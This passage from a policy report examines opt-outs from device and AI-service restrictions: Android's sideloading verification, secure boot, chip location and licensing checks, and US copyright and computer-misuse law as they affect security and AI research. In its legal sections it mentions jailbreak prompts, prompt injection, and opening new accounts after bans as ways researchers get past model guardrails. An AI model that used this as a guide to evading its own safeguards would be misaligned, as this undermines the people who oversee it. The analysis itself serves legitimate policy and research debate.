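| Advanced flow | No | Anyone who has turned it on | Complete a one-time setup with a one-day wait |
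| Android Debug Bridge (ADB) | No | Anyone with a computer and a cable | Install each app by command |
| Employer's managed store | No | People with managed devices | Nothing new |

The limited account is free and meant for students and hobbyists. To enforce the cap, Google requires each user to give the developer an identifier for their device, which the developer enters in Google's console (TechBriefly, 2025). This suits a class or a small research group, but not a privacy tool with a few hundred users, who may also not want Google to have a list of their devices.

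The advanced flow is the real opt-out, because the phone's owner completes it without involving the developer. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps.

1. The owner opens the phone's developer options and finds the setting for apps from unverified developers.
2. They turn it on, prove that they can unlock the phone, and confirm that nobody is pressuring them.
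3. They restart the phone.
4. They wait 24 hours.
5. They return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

Each step is meant to interrupt fraud in which a caller frightens someone into installing malware while staying on the line. Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the restart cuts off the call and any remote access, and that the wait gives the victim time to check the caller's story. This is a sensible defence against a caller who needs the money within the hour, but it would do less against a scammer who has spent weeks winning someone's trust.

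Installing by cable has no waiting period. Google recommends it to people who want to modify an app and run it on their own phone, so most tinkerers with a computer can continue as before. The seven-day option may leave them with an outdated app if they let it lapse, because Google says that updates to unregistered apps fail when the advanced flow is off. To update the app, they would have to turn the flow on again or connect a cable.

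Developers in countries under comprehensive US sanctions show why an opt-out for users can be better than a special account for developers. Google says it cannot legally do business with these developers, so they cannot verify. It does not run the check on phones in those countries, but people elsewhere who want the developers' apps will have to install them through the advanced flow or over a cable.

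### What happened after 30 September 2026

Enforcement began on schedule in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but it covered less than Google had first announced. It applied to seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). Google had told developers in July that the deadline would not yet apply to sideloaded apps or to other stores. F-Droid's users in the four countries could therefore keep installing apps without the advanced flow.

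A few days earlier, F-Droid had announced the largest update to its app in ten years (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). The store's survival so far is weak evidence about the rule's effects, because the rule does not yet apply to it.

On 19 November Google said it would extend the check to all countries from January 2027, starting with the same seven distributors and reaching every source of apps over several months. It also raised the cap on limited accounts from 20 devices to 50. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, and adds that the rest is a small number, though it still matters to the developers of those apps.

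That percentage counts installs, so a few hundred very popular apps dominate it. In a country with 100 million phones and 50 installed apps on each, 1% would still be 50 million installs. The percentage also doesn't measure how many small developers have stayed out.

The advanced flow has not had a proper test either. Until the check covers sideloaded apps, few people have a reason to complete the setup. In a poll by Android Authority earlier in 2026, 82% of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open. The respondents were self-selected readers of a site for Android enthusiasts, and their answers do not show how many people would give up partway. A useful test would count how many people start the flow in 2027, how many return after the wait, and how many of those who return are victims of fraud.

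### Whether Google can take the route away

Keep Android Open, a campaign associated with F-Droid, objects that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services rather than the Android operating system. Google updates Play Services on its own, so it could tighten or remove the flow at any time without an operating system update or the owner's consent.

Some of the campaign's other claims are out of date or exaggerated. It still says on its site that the flow has not been released, and it describes the rule as having "no opt-out" even though it lists the steps for opting out just below. But Google's own account supports the campaign's point about control. Google delivers the verification requirement through Play Services so that it can reach phones running Android 7, which dates from 2016. If Google can add a restriction to phones that old, it can also change the exception to that restriction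 in the same way.

So far, Google has used that control to loosen the rule. It added the advanced flow after the protests, left sideloaded apps out of the first phase and more than doubled the cap on limited accounts. These changes help the people affected, but nobody outside Google could have required them. Google has promised that sideloading is "not going anywhere", without committing to a notice period or a limit on how long the wait can become.

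### What made some opt-outs last

| Opt-out | Who had to offer it | Permission needed | Main cost to the owner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch on Windows 8 PCs | Every certified manufacturer | None | A few minutes in the firmware settings | Still common after the rule lapsed |
| Windows RT devices | Nobody; Microsoft prohibited it | Not available | Not applicable | Owners stuck with an abandoned system |
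| Apple's policy for each system | Nobody; Apple chose to | None | Restart and sign-in | Available since 2020 |
| Huawei's unlock codes | Nobody | A code from Huawei | A request | Ended in 2018 |
| Xiaomi's unlocking | Nobody | Xiaomi's approval | Application, wait, erased phone | Rationed |
| Android's advanced flow | Nobody; Google chose to | None | One day | Not yet tested on sideloaded apps |

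A written requirement helped PC owners because it bound many companies at once. A manufacturer that dropped the switch would lose its certification, and within three years customers expected it as an ordinary feature. Apple's record suggests that a company can keep an opt-out without such a rule, though the record is short. Microsoft wrote the Windows 8 rule and could also repeal it, which it did in 2015. Drafters often overlook this weakness. A law or a contract with customers would have been harder to withdraw.

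The permission column shows more clearly which cases are durable. A PC owner can turn off secure boot even if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Huawei's scheme depended on the company issuing codes, so Huawei could end it by no longer answering requests. An application process also lets a company reduce access gradually, by lowering the quota or lengthening the queue, without announcing that it has removed the option.

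Requiring a wait instead of an identity check keeps the opt-out open to people who cannot pass such a check. OpenAI's Daybreak programme would reject the pseudonymous maintainer and the 17-year-old, but both can complete the advanced flow. The owner also leaves no application on file. But a delay works only against a threat that depends on speed, so a drafter should name that threat before choosing a waiting period.

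These six cases come from three kinds of device, and commercial interests explain some of the outcomes. PC makers sell to companies that install their own systems, but phone makers have few such customers. A legal requirement might be needed most where the seller has the least reason to offer an opt-out.

### A remote service can still refuse the machine

Secure boot is a local check, so the owner's opt-out changes only what the machine itself will run. A company running an online service can still ask for signed evidence about the machine and reject the machine on that basis. At start-up, many PCs record in a security chip called a TPM whether secure boot was on and which keys approved the software. The TPM can sign this record for a remote verifier. Someone who keeps secure boot on but enrols their own key may therefore look different to the company from someone who uses only Microsoft's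 keys.

Services have begun to use such information. Since 2025 the PC game *Battlefield 6* has required secure boot as a defence against cheating. A Linux developer who has turned it off can run any program, but has to turn it on again to play. Apple tells Mac app developers to trust a key only if the system is set to Full Security, so the owner of a Mac with two systems would have to restart in the unmodified one. Switching like this is inconvenient but workable, except for a researcher who has to use the service from the modified system.

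Google's advanced flow for installing unregistered apps starts in a phone's developer options, and some banking apps refuse to run while those options are on. Google says that owners can turn the options off afterwards and keep the permission to install unregistered apps. Designers of any opt-out should check whether using it leaves a trace that causes refusals elsewhere, because people who opt out may then lose more than they gain.

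### What a hosted AI service could copy

A hosted AI model runs on the company's computers, so the user owns only the device and perhaps the client program. An opt-out like the PC switch can therefore cover what happens on the user's side. Claude Code already has one. A user can start it in a mode that edits files and runs commands without asking permission. The user does not have to apply for this, and the main risk is to their own machine and data.

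A company that checks for an unmodified client could offer a similar choice. The user would turn on a setting that allows other programs, sign in again and wait a day. The service would then accept any client at the metered price, with the same safeguards on the model's answers. The researcher from the earlier example, who added a logging function to the company's client, could continue working without showing a passport or explaining the project. If the company sent a warning when the wait began, the real account holder would have time to notice if a thief had changed the setting. For users who already have metered API access, the company would only need to keep that access open and promise notice before ending it.

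The same method would not work for the safeguards on dangerous requests. A PC owner who turns off secure boot mostly puts their own computer at risk, but someone who turns off a model's refusals to develop exploits puts other people at risk. A 24-hour waiting period would not stop an attacker who is planning a break-in, because they can wait a day. It also would have done little against the fraudulent accounts in the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported, because their operators could have waited out the same 24 hours for all of them at once.

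Google's cap on limited accounts is also hard to transfer. Somebody has to buy each phone, which gives the exemption a natural limit. An AI company could offer a small amount of less restricted use without ID, but one person could open many accounts and combine their allowances. To prevent this, the company would have to link accounts through payment cards, phone numbers or devices, which would mean collecting much of the identifying information the exemption was meant to avoid. An anonymous allowance is safest for uses that would do little harm even with many accounts combined. These could include unusual clients, automated prompts for a study of refusals, and tests of the model on harmless questions, but not the development of working attacks.

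## Exempting small-scale and local use: checks built into AI chips

Someone who fails an account check can still download an open-weight model and run it on hardware they control, as Hugging Face did in July. This works only as long as the hardware runs whatever its owner loads. Lawmakers and researchers are considering checks built into AI chips, to stop smuggling and to verify compliance with future rules about how companies train and use large models. Most of these proposals would not affect small users, either because they set a size threshold or because they cover only certain chips.

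### Location checks and the US bills

Location checks are the closest to becoming compulsory. In the usual method, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100 × *t* kilometres of the server. A smuggler who has not copied the chip's signing key cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. But an honest owner with a slow connection may be unable to prove that a chip is in the right country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

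Nvidia already offers a free location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which uses communication delays and server data to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, but gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits.

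The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect smuggling of advanced chips shipped abroad. The methods could include inspections, location signals or "company attestations", which here probably means signed statements. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach this and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed to attach them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

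*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and applies to covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler could move chips before an inspector arrived.

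This text does not distinguish between users by size. A university in Ohio that buys its chips in the United States would not have to do anything, while one in Malaysia could face a check on a single server, and perhaps another when it sold that server to a neighbour. A rule about advanced chips can also affect home users. In 2023, US controls on exports to China covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, because of its performance. Whether the final law affects people outside the United States who own one powerful graphics card will therefore depend on how it defines a covered product.

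### Proposals to check what a chip is doing

A chip's location does not show what the chip is used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check that large AI projects follow agreed rules. In its on-chip option, security features in each chip would record the code, models and data the chip used, for confidential analysis. Some of these features are already common in AI chips, but nobody has built the full system. Countries would also have to trust chips from suppliers they consider hostile, and might have to replace older chips that are not secure enough.

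Another option is to record a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device to do this at sites with about 100,000 AI chips or more.

1. The device computes a hash of all the data that enters or leaves the site.
2. It sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator receives a copy through a passive optical splitter and can check that nothing else has leaked.
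3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks the data against the rules without showing it to the inspector.

Licensing would give the authorities more power than either method. In a typical design, a chip needs a signed licence that covers a fixed period or amount of work, and it slows down or stops if the owner does not renew the licence. Representative Bill Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, the type of chip most AI models run on, and verification before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) mentions no exemption for small users. Without one, a researcher who bought hardware to avoid an application process would have to apply for a licence to keep using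 it.

| Mechanism | What the checker learns | Status in early December 2026 | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia product; US bill pending | Rental clouds outside the US; under the bill, advanced chips abroad |
| Workload attestation | Which code, model and data a chip used | Proposal that builds on existing features | Users of thousands of chips for months |
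| Renewable licence | Whether a chip may run, and probably who operates it | Planned bill | "Advanced GPUs", not yet defined |
| Traffic recording | Hashes, plus test results on selected data | Published design, no device built | Data centres with about 100,000 chips |

### How far a small user is from the threshold

Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as the computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. The lowest plausible reading is 2,000 chips for two months, or 2.88 million chip-hours.

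For a university laboratory, the table uses a demanding example, Moonshot's Kimi K2, the predecessor of the Kimi K3 model that bitcoin researchers used. Its roughly one trillion parameters take up about a terabyte. Sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the model and leave room to record its internal activity. Retraining every parameter commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes in all. That would fill 114 chips without any working space, so the table assumes 256. For a person with one graphics card, the table uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. The durations in the table are assumptions.

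| Job | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small add-on for Kimi K2 | 16 | 3 days | 1,152 | 0.04% |
| Study Kimi K2's internal activity | 16 | 1 week | 2,688 | 0.09% |
| Retrain all of Kimi K2 | 256 | 1 week | 43,008 | 1.5% |
| Run gpt-oss-20b without a break | 1 | 1 year | 8,760 | 0.3% |

The last figure is too high, because a gaming card is slower than the chips in the definition. Newer models may need more hardware, but even a job ten times as large as the biggest one here would use only 15% of the threshold. With this threshold, the exemption would cover almost any work a laboratory or hobbyist could do on their own machines.

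### Small jobs inside large data centres

Many researchers rent chips or use a shared facility. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer has more than 5,000 AI chips, so the site could count as large even though most projects on it would not. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to account for all the computing at such sites, because an operator could otherwise hide a forbidden training run among smaller jobs. Someone who rents sixteen chips may therefore have to let the operator explain their work to an inspector.

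In the traffic-recording design, the operator must also store the contents of the traffic for as long as it may need to prove compliance. The design focuses on sites that answer requests to hosted language models, so the stored data would include users' prompts. A security tester who has promised a client confidentiality would face the same problem as under Anthropic's retention rule, even on a small job.

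An agreement could let operators report small jobs only by their chip-hours. But a company could then split a large training run among hundreds of accounts, and operators would have to check identities again to prevent that. The same problem applies to an anonymous allowance on a hosted model. The exemption is therefore most secure for people who own their hardware.

### Could the threshold fall?

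A fixed threshold can become stricter as chips get faster. Suppose a law sets the limit at the amount of computing that 2,000 of today's chips do in two months, and chips double in speed every two years. A laboratory with sixteen of today's chips would need more than 20 years to reach the limit, but with sixteen new chips ten years from now, it would need less than eight months. Baker and colleagues try to avoid this by tying their definition to the scale of the most advanced AI development, and they note that today's industrial computing power may later be available to consumers.

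However, they also acknowledge that a powerful model might be dangerous even when someone runs it on a small scale. If governments came to believe that, they would have a reason to lower the threshold. How easily they could do so depends on the method of verification. Power meters and similar sensors cannot reliably detect small jobs, which fall within their margin of error. Sampling has a similar weakness. If a share *p* of an operator's records is false, an inspector who checks *k* records at random finds a false one with probability

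1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection if one record in a thousand is false. If only one in a million is false, the inspector would need about 3.2 million checks for the same chance.

Features built into chips would remove much of this practical protection. Baker and colleagues suggest that on-chip checks or network taps might make even small uses of an advanced model verifiable, for example by encrypting the model so that only approved chips could run it. Any exemption for small users would then depend entirely on the rules.

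Location tracking shows how quickly an optional feature can become a requirement. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU* reported that Nvidia's tool was optional when announced in December 2025, and that the company dismissed claims that its chips had "kill switches". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that by early November 2026, cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The wider requirement came later that month.

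Technical difficulty did not prevent this for long. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could do it. So far the tool covers data-centre chips, and Nvidia has not announced a similar requirement for gaming cards.

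### Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted the use of gaming cards before. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards that gamers wanted, it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with software that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another to stop people from removing the limit. By May it was adding the limit to new versions of several faster cards, but not to cards people had already bought.

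The limit mostly affected people who mined on their own gaming cards, including those who mined part-time to help pay for the card. They had no official way to turn it off, while large miners could buy a separate line of Nvidia products made for mining. Nvidia restricted the consumer product and gave industrial users an alternative, which is the reverse of what the AI proposals intend.

The limit on mining speed did not work for long. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without it. That August, mining software recovered about 70% of the full speed on restricted cards, and by May 2022 another program had restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and users found that a driver released the following month no longer applied the limit.

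The case supports the worry that a manufacturer can restrict consumer hardware without any law and extend the restriction within months. It also suggests that skilled users may get around such a limit, but a researcher whose employer forbids unofficial software could not rely on that. An AI restriction might last longer than the mining limit, which lost its purpose when Ethereum stopped using mining, because concern about dangerous AI is unlikely to disappear in the same way.

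A similar limit for AI would also be harder to restrict to harmful uses. Ethereum mining used one recognisable algorithm, but fine-tuning a model to write malware involves nearly the same calculations as fine-tuning it to detect malware. A limit based only on the pattern of calculations would have to slow both or neither.

### Can chip checks be narrower than account checks?

Supporters of verification argue that it can intrude less than the checks AI companies use now. An inspector checking only whether a data centre trained a forbidden model does not need to see a researcher's passport or know their employer or reasons. Baker and colleagues want to limit verification to large-scale computing, use methods that protect confidential data, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also argue that checking how exported chips are used could replace some bans on whole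 countries. Researchers in countries that cannot buy advanced chips today might then gain access.

This argument is strong for the pseudonymous maintainer who will not show ID, provided they own their hardware. It is weaker for people who use hosted models, because the operator would still keep their data. It also does little for someone who studies or modifies a chip's firmware, since a check based on secure boot would probably reject the modified version. The privacy protections mostly exist only as designs, while the location tracking that Nvidia is making compulsory already exists.

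If a manufacturer builds a feature into a chip, every buyer gets it, including those below the threshold, and the manufacturer can later extend its use through software. Network taps and sensors are installed at a particular site, and some would work with existing chips. Rules that rely on them could apply to the largest data centres without changing the hardware that a university or a hobbyist buys.

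## Legal permission to test locked systems: copyright and computer-misuse law

Skilled users got around Nvidia's mining limit, but getting past a lock can be illegal even on a device the user owns. In the United States, the main legal obstacle is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 copyright law. Computer-misuse laws are another obstacle when the system belongs to someone else. Lawmakers and officials have made exceptions to both for researchers, who must still get past the lock themselves.

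### What section 1201 forbids

The U.S. Copyright Office explains that section 1201, with some exceptions, bans people from circumventing a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or disabling the lock, without the copyright owner's authority. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban covers locks on phones, cars and voting machines as well as on films and music. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law firm's guide, tells businesses and researchers that a person can violate the ban without infringing anyone's copyright.

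A separate ban covers making or supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention. Anyone injured by a violation of either ban can sue for between $200 and $2,500 per act or tool without proving a loss. Wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain are crimes, with up to five years in prison for a first offence.

Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into the law, but the two most relevant to researchers are narrow. The exception for security testing requires the computer's owner or operator to authorise the test. Courts must also consider whether the tester used the results only to improve that owner's security or shared them directly with the developer, which makes publication risky. The exception for encryption research requires a good-faith attempt to get permission first. Courts also consider whether the person studies, works or has training in the field,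 which disadvantages self-taught hobbyists.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions to the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Petitioners have to show that the ban is likely to obstruct lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years. The Copyright Office must weigh, among other factors, the ban's effect on research, teaching and news reporting, and the effect of circumvention on the market for the works (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

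A temporary exemption lets a researcher circumvent a lock, but it does not let anyone supply a tool for doing so. This matters little to a university team that can write its own software, but a less skilled owner may be unable to use the exemption.

### Edward Felten's music-watermark paper

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to attack several of its technologies for protecting music. Four were watermarks, faint signals in a recording that a player could detect and respond to. Participants had about three weeks to remove the signals without noticeably damaging the sound. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox concluded that they had defeated all four. They gave up any claim to the prize of up to $10,000 because winners had to keep their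 methods secret.

A scientific workshop in Pittsburgh accepted the team's paper for April 2001. On 9 April, Matthew Oppenheim of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), who was also SDMI's secretary, wrote to Felten. Oppenheim argued that the contest's terms allowed the attack but not its disclosure, and that publishing "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA. He sent copies of the letter to Princeton's general counsel and the workshop's programme chair. On 26 April, the day Felten was due to present the paper, he announced that the team was withdrawing it.

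The RIAA then said it had never intended to sue. In June the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued on the researchers' behalf to establish their right to publish. The researchers presented the paper at another conference in August, after the industry dropped its objection. In November a federal judge dismissed the case because no live dispute remained.

The known harm was a delay of less than four months to a finished paper. But the dismissal also left later researchers with no ruling to rely on. The Justice Department had told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying access controls, which was reassuring but did not bind the record companies.

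None of the exceptions would clearly have protected the team. A watermark is not encryption, and the exception for security testing covers access to computers. A temporary exemption might not have helped either, because the dispute was about publishing the method, which a copyright owner could describe as supplying a tool.

### The Sony BMG rootkit

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software called XCP on Windows PCs. XCP included a rootkit, which conceals programs from the computer's owner. The rootkit hid every file whose name began with "$sys$", so malware could hide by using the same prefix. Customers had bought about 2.1 million of the discs.

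J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student who worked with Felten, found security problems in the software weeks before the public heard of them. He and Felten delayed disclosure for several weeks while they consulted lawyers about the DMCA. Halderman had reason to be careful because in 2003 another maker of CD protection had threatened to sue him for showing that users could defeat its product by holding down the Shift key. The company quickly withdrew the threat.

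Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist who had found the rootkit on his own computer, published his analysis first, on 31 October. Malware that used the rootkit to hide appeared within two weeks, and Sony BMG recalled the discs in mid-November. Halderman and Felten then showed that the company's removal program created a new security hole that let any website run code on the PC.

This case is stronger evidence of public harm than the watermark paper, because people kept buying and playing the discs during the delay. It does not show that anyone was attacked in those weeks. The known malware appeared after Russinovich's article, so disclosure carried its own risk. But disclosure also led to the recall, and legal advice delayed disclosure for reasons unrelated to protecting users.

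In November 2006, a year after the recall, the Librarian of Congress exempted security tests of CDs with this type of flaw. In 2010 a similar exemption covered video games on PCs. Exemptions for one product at a time protect people who study a problem that is already public, but not whoever finds the first flaw in a new kind of device.

### The security-research exemption, 2015 to 2024

In 2015 the Librarian adopted an exemption that covered security research on many kinds of device. Its conditions have changed as follows.

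| Condition | 2015 | 2018 | 2021, renewed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted systems | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and implantable medical devices that no patient uses | Any device the researcher lawfully acquired, or any system whose owner or operator authorises the work | As in 2018 |
| Starting date | After 12 months, except for voting machines | Immediately | Immediately |
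| Purpose | Solely good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw | Same | Same |
| Setting | A controlled environment designed to avoid harm | An environment designed to avoid harm | As in 2018 |
| Use of the findings | Mainly to promote security or safety, and not in a way that helps infringement | Same | Same |
| Other laws | Breaking any other law forfeits the exemption | Same | Other laws still apply, but breaking one no longer forfeits the exemption |

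The 12-month delay gave other regulators, such as those for vehicles and medical devices, time to respond. In the 2018 round, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups asked for a wider exemption (CDT, 2018). The resulting change let researchers study industrial and commercial equipment too.

Before the 2021 change, a researcher who broke an unrelated rule during a test could also become liable under section 1201. The exemption's current text states that it gives no defence under other laws.

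The exemption in the first row of the table is the most important for AI. If the company in the running example had encrypted its client program, the exemption would let a researcher break that encryption on their own laptop to look for a security flaw. But the model runs on the company's computers, where the exemption covers circumvention only if the owner or operator authorises it. The exemption therefore gives outsiders broad rights over products they buy and very few over hosted services.

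### Evidence of its effect

Research on voting machines is the clearest example of work that relies on the exemption. The DEF CON security conference holds an annual "Voting Village" where participants attack real equipment. *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (Blaze and Bellovin, 2026) says that participants have found and exploited flaws in systems then in use in the United States, and that the exemption keeps this work from leading to lawsuits under section 1201. Blaze and Bellovin are academics who helped win the exemption in 2015.

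The Software Freedom Conservancy's renewal petition (2026) also cites privacy researchers and hobbyists who want to stop their devices from sending out personal data. The locks they face include encrypted firmware and developer passwords. Hobbyists can benefit from the exemption because it does not require an employer, a qualification or an identity document.

Threats have continued despite the exemption. Blaze and Bellovin state under penalty of perjury that copyright holders threatened one of them with litigation over voting software during the past three years. They also know of software makers that threatened journalists for reporting on security research. In another renewal petition, Specter (2026) cites a study from the same year by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas as evidence that many researchers still face legal threats and worry about the DMCA.

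A working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the best-known survey, of 414 security researchers, in December 2016. Sixty per cent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. The main part of the exemption had taken effect less than two months before publication, so the survey is better evidence of the problem than of the exemption's effect. It also measured what researchers might do, not how often they had stayed silent.

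No comparable survey has measured the same fear before and after the exemption. The petitions are not a substitute, because petitioners have to argue that the need continues. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the exemption gives researchers and their lawyers an answer to a threat under section 1201, and that some established projects depend on that answer. It is unknown how many additional flaws researchers have found because of the exemption.

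### The 2024 petition for AI research

Researchers also test AI models for problems that may be unrelated to security, such as racial bias, inaccurate answers or sexual images of real people. In the rulemaking that ended in 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption for this work, which participants came to call "trustworthiness" research.

Its supporters included academics, the bug bounty company HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which represents security companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section also endorsed an exemption. The section's support is notable because its prosecutors would handle cases against people who abused an exemption.

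The Librarian rejected the petition in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports the Office's view that an exemption would not resolve the harms the researchers described. Those harms came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms through account bans and terms of service, and changing section 1201 would not affect that control. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) says that the Office's recommendations must follow the statute's legal and evidentiary requirements, and that Congress or other agencies may act on such issues.

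The Office also said that three common research methods do not, on their own, count as circumvention. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which hosts the Hacking Policy Council, these are using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing a limit on the number of requests. The Council had asked for this clarification. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says the ruling provided some clarity but not the full protection HackerOne had sought.

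The table applies the ruling to five situations. The last two assume that a company has put an encrypted model on a device the researcher owns.

| Act | Position under section 1201 | What may still stop the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a jailbreak prompt | Not circumvention, in the Office's view | Terms of service, an account ban |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Not circumvention, in the Office's view | Computer-misuse law, identity checks |
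| Getting around a request limit | Not circumvention, in the Office's view | Terms of service, computer-misuse law |
| Decrypting the model to look for a security flaw | Circumvention, but the security exemption can cover it | The exemption's conditions, other laws |
| Decrypting the model to look for bias | Probably illegal | Section 1201 itself |

The last two rows describe the same act on the same device, but only one is lawful, because of its purpose. This distinction is awkward for exploratory work, since a researcher may not know in advance what kind of flaw they will find. A project that starts by looking for leaks of private data fits the exemption more easily than one that starts by comparing the model's advice to different ethnic groups.

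The first three rows are also less certain than a formal exemption would make them, because courts may give weight to the Office's reading but do not have to follow it. In 2025 Reddit and Google each sued data-scraping companies under section 1201, alleging that the companies had bypassed systems meant to stop automated searches. Those disputes concern commercial copying, but a broad ruling for the plaintiffs could weaken the Office's assurance about request limits.

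### The rulemaking due to conclude in 2027

The exemptions adopted in 2024 expire in October 2027. On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intended to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030 without new evidence from its supporters.

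Petitioners also filed 25 requests for new or wider exemptions, which the Office grouped into ten classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter article, names six, which concern captions, disc playback, tracking software on smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of the six would protect research into an AI model's bias. Anyone who plans to rely on a new exemption would need to check the Office's notice for the other four. Petitions were due by 24 August 2026, so a class that nobody had proposed by then would ordinarily have to wait for the next round.

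Supporters of the proposed classes have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

Two renewed exemptions let researchers at nonprofit universities break locks on films and electronic books to analyse large collections of them. Gayed quotes the Office as confirming, in reply to a publishers' association, that this includes compiling data sets to train AI models. Within the exemptions' limits, these researchers can therefore break locks to assemble training data, but they have no equivalent exemption for breaking locks to test the finished model for bias.

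The dispute over medical devices shows how an established exemption can become uncertain. Gayed reports that AdvaMed, a trade association, submitted sworn statements from device executives, and that Philips and entertainment industry groups also objected. The Office decided that the new evidence might make its earlier record unreliable. The exemption's supporters now have to argue their case in full, even though an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against the exemption only eight weeks earlier. Security researchers could face the same burden in 2030 if a manufacturer brings strong enough evidence.

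### Computer-misuse law and the Justice Department's policy

Someone who tests a hosted service uses another person's computer, so copyright is only part of the legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 prohibits people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding their authorisation. It allows criminal prosecution and, for some losses, private lawsuits.

For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Academics who wanted to create fictitious accounts to test job websites for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to decide. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the court held that breaking such terms would not by itself violate the CFAA. The following year, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people exceed their authorised access when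 they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they only use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

These rulings help a researcher who sends jailbreak prompts through a valid account, but they help less after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a written order to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a similar order may avoid liability under section 1201, if the Copyright Office is right, but still face a CFAA claim.

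In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases where the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith security research. The department's definition of such research closely follows the one in the 2021 copyright exemption, but refers to online services as well as devices. The tester must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw to extort money from the system's owner does not qualify.

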